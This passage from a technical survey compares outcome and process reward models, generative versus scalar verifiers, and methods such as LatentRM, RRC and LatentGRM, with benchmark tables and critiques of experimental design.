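In the MMLU-Pro comparison, the ORMs' and PRMs' training labels differ in quality as well as detail. The ORMs learned from an answer key that is almost always right, and the test also measured whether the chosen answer was right. The PRMs learned from labels that another model generated for each step. In mathematics, where both kinds of verifier learned from the same human judgements, the generative ORM had a slight advantage in best-of-16.

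A fairer comparison would use an ORM trained on MMLU-Pro with the 70-billion-parameter model's labels, counting a solution as correct only if that model accepted every step. If this ORM fell to the level of the PRMs, the quality of the labels would explain the gap. If it stayed ahead, judging step by step would be the more likely cause.

Multiple-choice questions may also favour the ORMs. A verifier that can produce the correct answer can compare it with the solution's choice without checking the reasoning, much as GenRM sometimes solved a problem itself. The test with replaced steps used only mathematics, so it doesn't rule this out for law or history.

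The comparison between the two ORMs is the most useful for the dispute about generative verifiers, because both learned from the same outcome labels. The generative ORM's lead supports the use of written reasoning outside mathematics, but it combines the effects of the reasoning, QwQ's text and averaging ten checks.

### One recipe for the generative PRM

Lee's generative PRM also has a problem that Khalifa and colleagues reported for ThinkPRM, which is that its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Averaging ten such scores gives only about eleven clearly different values, from no acceptances to ten. If all ten checks reject both of two solutions, the PRM has almost no basis for choosing between them. This may partly explain why it did worse with few solutions to choose from, since it is then less likely that at least one gets a high score.

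The other problem is that rejecting one step makes ThinkPRM more likely to reject the steps after it. Lee's version stops at the first rejection, so a false alarm on step 2 ends the check before the PRM can correct it. Sampling more checks helps only if some of them avoid the same false alarm. The generative ORM writes about the whole solution before it gives a verdict, so it can revise an earlier judgement.

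More recent methods may avoid some of these faults. Lee's team did not test GenPRM's use of code or R-PRM's more structured analysis, because both were designed mainly for mathematics. The team also used no reinforcement learning, to avoid adding more differences between the models, and trained only a small set of added parameters in each model.

The choice of recipe could matter a lot. Fan and colleagues report a ProcessBench score of 59.1 for ThinkPRM-14B, compared with 85.2 for their own, smaller PRM. They tested their PRM only on mathematics and agent tasks, so it is unknown whether it would do as well in law or medicine.

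No other team seems to have repeated the four-way comparison, but others have worked on PRMs for many subjects. In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a PRM to judge whether the steps of an argument fit together, instead of whether each one is correct in isolation, so that it relies less on knowledge of a particular subject. They report consistent gains outside mathematics, including when the PRM trains on one subject and judges another. If these gains hold, the weak results of earlier PRMs in these subjects may partly reflect what their labels measured.

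### Choosing a verifier

The generative models' accuracy comes at a high cost. These are the times that Lee and colleagues measured for judging one MMLU-Pro solution:

| Verifier | Seconds per solution | Relative to scalar |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar ORM or PRM | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Generative PRM | 0.0306 | 61 |
| Generative ORM | 0.0571 | 114 |

The generative PRM is faster than the generative ORM because it stops at the first rejected step. The accuracy figures compare verifiers given the same number of solutions, not the same amount of computation. On the Llama-3.1-8B solutions, the generative ORM reached 63.8% when choosing among 4 solutions and 67.6% among 8, while the scalar models reached 64.9% among 16. The generative ORM could therefore save some generator compute, but the study doesn't show whether the saving would offset the compute used for its checks.

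The team turns its results into recommendations:

| Situation | Recommended verifier |
|---|---|
| Short solutions, accurate step labels and little time | Scalar PRM |
| Long solutions or frequent recoveries | Generative ORM, or scalar ORM if compute is short |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Generative ORM |
| Noisy labels | Either ORM |
| Strict limits on compute | Either scalar model |
| Little training data | Either generative model |

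These recommendations apply to choosing among finished solutions. An ORM trained only on complete solutions is not an obvious replacement for a PRM that guides a search, because an unfinished solution has no final answer to judge.

The ranking may also differ when a verifier is used to train a generator. Rahman and colleagues trained a generator using their reasoning verifier's final verdicts as the reward, and it averaged 47.4% in mathematics. Using the answer key as the reward gave 43.9%, so perfect outcome labels were not the best reward in that experiment. Nobody has run the same comparison across Lee's 14 subjects.

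## Scalar scores computed after written reasoning

A model can write out a check v of the input x and still give its verdict through a value head:

score = w · h(x, v), with v sampled from the model

Computing a scalar score after written reasoning separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the scalar score, which most comparisons change together. Comparing this design with a plain scalar model tests whether the reasoning helps, and comparing it with a generative model that writes the same kind of check tests whether the scalar score helps. Nearly all the experiments with this design judge whole responses to a request, not steps.

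### A critique before the score

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built an early version from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it in three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.
2. It writes its own critiques of the training responses, and these replace the larger model's.
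3. It receives a value head and learns to score the better of two responses higher after its own critiques. It also keeps practising critiques, so that it doesn't lose the ability to write them.

On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model was 4.65 percentage points more accurate than a plain scalar model from the same base, and the larger one was 5.84 points more accurate. The second stage was essential, because training the value head on the larger model's critiques instead lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 5.60 points, more than the critiques had added. A head trained this way still has to work with the model's own critiques at test time, and these are probably worse than the ones it learned from.

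Poor critiques can lower a scalar reward model's benchmark scores even if the model is trained with them. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave scalar models critiques written by other models. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised all five benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, while critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model raised two of the scores and lowered three.

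Ankner and colleagues show that written reasoning can improve a value head's scores. They did not train a comparison model that writes its score as text, so their results do not show whether a value head is better than a written score.

### LatentRM's writer and scorer

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, made that comparison in July 2026. They also changed how the model learns to reason. A model that imitates critiques gets no information about which critiques help the value head, so they built a model, LatentRM, that is rewarded for exactly this. ("Latent" is a statistical term here for a quantity that the training data don't contain. The reasoning itself is ordinary text.)

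LatentRM consists of a generator and a scorer, both copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The generator reads a request and all the candidate responses, sets out criteria, assesses each response and gives it a score from 0.0 to 10.0. The scorer reads the same input and the generator's output. Its value head then computes a separate score for each response, using the scorer's internal state at the point in the text just before the generator's score for that response.

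The scorer's numbers imply a probability for every possible ranking. Number the responses from best to worst according to the training label, and let sᵢ be the score of response i. The probability of the correct ranking is

P(correct ranking) = Πᵢ [ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ], with j running from i to the last response

This is the chance of picking the best response first, then the second best from those that remain, and so on. With two responses it reduces to σ(s₁ − s₂). LatentRM's objective is to maximise the average of log P(correct ranking) over the reasoning that the writer produces. Each round of training works as follows:

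1. The writer produces eight pieces of reasoning about the same responses.
2. The scorer reads each one and scores the responses. The reward for the reasoning is log P(correct ranking).
3. As in GRPO, the writer becomes more likely to produce reasoning that earns more than the average of the eight.
4. The scorer trains on the correct ranking, with the same eight pieces of reasoning as input.

Suppose response A solves the apple problem correctly and response B gets 16. With three pieces of reasoning instead of eight, a round might look like this:

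| Reasoning | Score of A | Score of B | P(correct ranking) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's subtraction should give 30 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.49 |
| Both methods look reasonable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| B is set out more clearly | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.38 | −0.97 | −0.43 |

A reward based only on the correct order would be the same for the top two rows. LatentRM's reward is higher for the row whose reasoning finds the mistake, because that reasoning leaves the scorer less uncertain. This reward also avoids a problem that slowed StepWiser's training, where the verifier got no training signal from a step if all its verdicts on that step agreed.

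A more standard method would give another model the correct ranking and train it to write the reasoning. Lee, Bai and colleagues decided against this because of the cost, and because such a model might invent a justification for whatever label it was given. ScalePRM's results support the second concern, since its checkers did worse when they were given the known answer.

### A number against a written score

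The team trained LatentRM and the models it was compared with on about 43,000 examples covering chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and responses designed to mislead a judge. The table shows how well each model ranked held-out responses from the same sources, measured by Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order).

| Model | Writes reasoning | Final score | Kendall's τ |
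|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | No | Value head | 0.673 |
| Generative, before reinforcement learning | Yes | Text | 0.497 |
| Generative | Yes | Text | 0.588 |
| Multitask | Yes | Value head | 0.706 |
| LatentRM | Yes | Value head | 0.712 |

If there are no ties, the generative model orders about 79% of pairs correctly, the plain scalar model 84% and LatentRM 86%. The plain scalar model beats the generative one in all five areas, and it also beats LatentRM on safety, by 0.929 to 0.850.

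The multitask model is the most useful for separating the effect of how the score is produced from the effect of the reasoning. Its reasoning is trained with the same reward as the generative model's, Kendall's τ for the written scores, but a value head produces the final scores. This raises τ from 0.588 to 0.706. In a separate test, the team trained a generative model and had a scalar model score the same text. Throughout training, the scalar model ranked responses much better than the written scores did. In these experiments, the way the model expresses its score matters a great deal, though the output form had made little difference when GenRM gave a verdict without reasoning.

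The improvement may not come entirely from the value head, because the head comes with a second 4-billion-parameter model. The scorer also reads the responses and trains directly on the correct rankings, so it may partly judge the responses without relying on the written reasoning. The team could have tested this with a second model that reads the same reasoning and answers in words. LatentRM's own training objective adds only 0.006 to the multitask model's result, and the team trained each model only once.

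### Unfamiliar tests change the order

The scalar model was no longer ahead on two benchmarks from outside the training sources. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small errors and is unaffected by style. PPE Correctness contains problems with checkable answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | PPE Correctness | PPE, mathematics |
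|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| Generative, before reinforcement learning | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 89.0 |
| Generative | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 85.6 |
| Multitask | 81.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 92.7 |

On RM-Bench, the generative model scores 5.6 points higher than the scalar one overall and 14.3 points higher on the hard part, where style is most misleading. On PPE Correctness it scores 1.8 points lower, despite a large lead in mathematics, because it does much worse on code and instruction-following. Reinforcement learning raised its RM-Bench score but lowered its PPE Correctness score by 3.2 points.

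The models that reason and then use a value head do best on both benchmarks. The multitask model scores almost 8 points higher than the generative model on PPE Correctness but only 0.4 points higher on RM-Bench. The scalar score therefore helps on some benchmarks and the written reasoning on others, and a scalar model's good results on familiar data are weak evidence of how it will do on other data.

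The comparison with the plain scalar model is not entirely fair, because that model scores each response separately, while the others receive all the responses to a problem at once. A model given several solutions can pick out the most common answer, much as self-consistency does. Some of the 9.5-point gap in mathematics between the scalar and generative models could come from this rather than from reasoning about each solution.

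The team also used the reward models for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Another language model then compared the trained models' responses, with a correction for length. The model trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model, but only 51.5% against the one trained with the generative model, even though LatentRM's rankings were much better. With about 1,000 comparisons, 51.5% could easily be due to chance.

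### Why good rankings can make poor rewards

Wang, Zhu and colleagues reported in *RRC* (August 2026) that generative reward models rank responses much better than scalar ones but add little when their scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained both kinds from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same labelled pairs, although the generative one also learned from human explanations of the labels. The generative model did significantly better on RM-Bench and another ranking test. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, when trained with rewards from the generative model, and 30.5% when trained with rewards from the scalar one.

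GRPO's updates depend on the size of the differences between rewards, so the rewards must show how much better one response is than another, not only their order. The usual way to get a number from a generative model is to compare each new response with a reference response and use the probability of the verdict "the new one is better". After written reasoning, this probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict.

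If an excellent response, a fairly good one and a bad one get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01, all three verdicts may be right, but the advantages are +0.33, +0.32 and −0.65. The generator therefore learns almost nothing about the difference between excellent and fairly good. The team measured this effect in a related model that scores one response at a time, and found that 42.3% of its probabilities were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and only 11.7% were in between.

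Their remedy, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses the verdicts and ignores the probabilities. It has two versions:

- In self-competitive ranking, the generative model compares every pair of responses in a group, and each response earns 0.1 for every win. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons.
- In anchor-guided ranking, each response earns 0.1 for every win against a fixed set of responses, called anchors, that an earlier model wrote.

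Either version can repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. When verdicts form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the self-competitive version accepts the best-supported verdicts first and drops any that would complete a cycle.

The table gives results for reward models with 8 billion parameters, when the generator reasons before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
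|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
| Anchor-guided ranking, eight votes | 41.3 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

The ranking methods use more comparisons, so the team also tested the probability method with an equal number, using the 3-billion-parameter reward model. Self-competitive ranking still scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, with 36.4% against 32.8%. On MATH-500 it led by only two problems, with 45.6% against 45.2%. At equal compute, ranking therefore seems to help mostly in chat, where quality comes in many degrees, while a mathematical solution is usually either right or wrong.

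Self-competitive ranking also doesn't fully capture how much better one response is than another. In any consistent ranking of eight responses, the win counts are 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether the responses are nearly equal or far apart. In such rankings, a larger gap in quality doesn't produce a larger gap in wins, contrary to the paper's claim. Anchors keep more information about the size of the gap, because two similar responses will beat about the same anchors.

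The team did not try converting the scalar model's scores into ranks in the same way, a control that would take no extra model calls. If the scalar model improved as much as the generative one, the benefit would come from evenly spaced rewards and not from the generative model's better judgement.

A value head that scores after the written reasoning also gives graded rewards, without a tournament. Nobody has yet compared LatentRM with RRC in the same training run.

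### Reasoning in internal states

Both methods still have to generate the full text of every check. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (October 2026) tried to keep the reasoning without writing most of it out. Their model, LatentGRM, compares two responses against a list of criteria. It produces a series of internal states and then names the better response in words, without a value head.

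Each state replaces about eight tokens of a written check. It is a weighted mixture of the vectors that represent ten words in the model's vocabulary, so the model can take it as input like an ordinary token. Training has two stages:

1. An encoder reads a written check and compresses it into states. A decoder has to reconstruct the rest of the check and the verdict from the states so far, which forces the states to keep useful information.
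2. The judge learns to produce such states itself, without a written check, and then to give its verdict.

Pretraining text contains no examples of hidden computation for the judge to imitate, so the compressed checks provide them. Random noise in the mixtures makes each run different, so LatentGRM can also combine the results of several runs by voting.

The team compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes out its checks, trained on the same 35,612 examples from the same Qwen3 models. With five votes, the 8-billion-parameter LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight tests, and the other judge averaged 68.1%. On four of those tests, LatentGRM used 8.9 to 9.2 times fewer generation steps and took 6.1 to 7.0 times less time.

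Nearly all of LatentGRM's small lead comes from one test, called Focus, where it scored 87.5% and the written judge 81.1%. Written reasoning may have been a handicap there, because a third judge, which gave only its verdict, scored 86.6%. The averages over the four tests that include this direct judge are:

| Judge | One vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Written reasoning | 67.4 | 72.1 |
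| Internal states | 70.4 | 73.5 |

With one vote, the judge that doesn't reason scores higher than the judge that writes out its reasoning, and nearly as high as LatentGRM. Written or latent reasoning helps mainly on the harder chat comparisons. Avoiding written reasoning does save compute, but on tasks where it adds little.

### What nobody can read

Because LatentGRM doesn't write out its reasoning, a person can't see why it preferred a response, and a generator has no comments to use when revising its work. Researchers also can't discard training checks that reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

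The team showed that the states do carry information about the criteria. They changed one criterion to favour a particular response, which typically multiplied the odds of that response by about 98. When they restored the original criteria but supplied the states the model had produced under the changed ones, the odds still rose by a factor of about 16.

To make the states readable, the team trained a separate interpreter to turn them back into text. It recovered the verdict on every criterion for 94.0% of the fully labelled test examples. But these states came from the encoder, which had read the written check that the interpreter had to recover. The test doesn't show that the interpreter can decode states the judge produced by itself.

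A more practical test used the interpreter's text as feedback for revising 240 responses. After revision, 57.5% met every criterion, compared with 56.7% using the written judge's feedback and 34.2% without feedback. The interpreter also receives the request, the criteria and the responses, so some of the useful feedback may come from those rather than from the states. The team didn't test feedback from an interpreter without access to the states.

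The interpreter's text doesn't show when it has made a mistake. In one example, the interpreter wrote a coherent and nearly complete evaluation but changed the verdict on one of 16 criteria.

LatentRM's reasoning is readable, but it may not explain the score. The writer is rewarded for helping the scorer rather than for giving correct scores itself. When the written scores ranked the worst response above the best, LatentRM's scorer often still ranked them correctly, and did so more often than the multitask model's scorer. This helps accuracy, but anyone who reads the reasoning in these cases will find an argument and a written score that contradict the final score.

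### From responses to steps

ThinkPRM and the generative PRM in the fourteen-subject study both produce scores that are too extreme. A value head that scores each step after the written check might give finer scores for best-of-N and weighted voting. LatentRM's design would need little change, since it already reads one number per response from a single text and could read one per step instead. The training loss would be cross-entropy on step labels rather than the probability of a ranking.

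It is less certain that accuracy would improve as much. LatentRM's value head is trained on rankings with up to eight places, while step labels usually mark a step only as right or wrong. A graded score helps find the first wrong step only if it puts more steps on the correct side of the threshold.

Comparisons between responses can also be used in guided search, where a PRM chooses among several versions of the same next step, but not on ProcessBench, which requires an absolute judgement of each step. They are also poorly suited to step rewards in reinforcement learning, because the steps of one solution are not alternatives to each other. Using RRC there would require the generator to write several versions of each step from the same starting point.

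Ankner and colleagues found that voting, by averaging over up to 16 critiques, improved accuracy only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. On those questions, the smaller model gained consistently only when responses were one or two sentences long. On longer responses, its accuracy fell after eight critiques. A single step is about that short, so voting might help more with steps than with whole solutions. But checking a late step also requires reading everything before it, and GenPRM gained most from voting on Olympiad problems, whose solutions are rarely short.

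Compressed reasoning would save the most computation in step-by-step search. If each state replaced eight tokens, GenPRM's average check would shrink from 345 tokens to about 43 states, and a search that scores 192 partial solutions would need about 8,300 generation steps for checking instead of 66,000. However, Yuan and colleagues tested LatentGRM on chat and instruction-following, not on mathematics, where reasoning may be harder to compress. A blend of ten words may be enough to record that a response is too long, but a check of 48 − 18, for example, has to keep the exact value 30.
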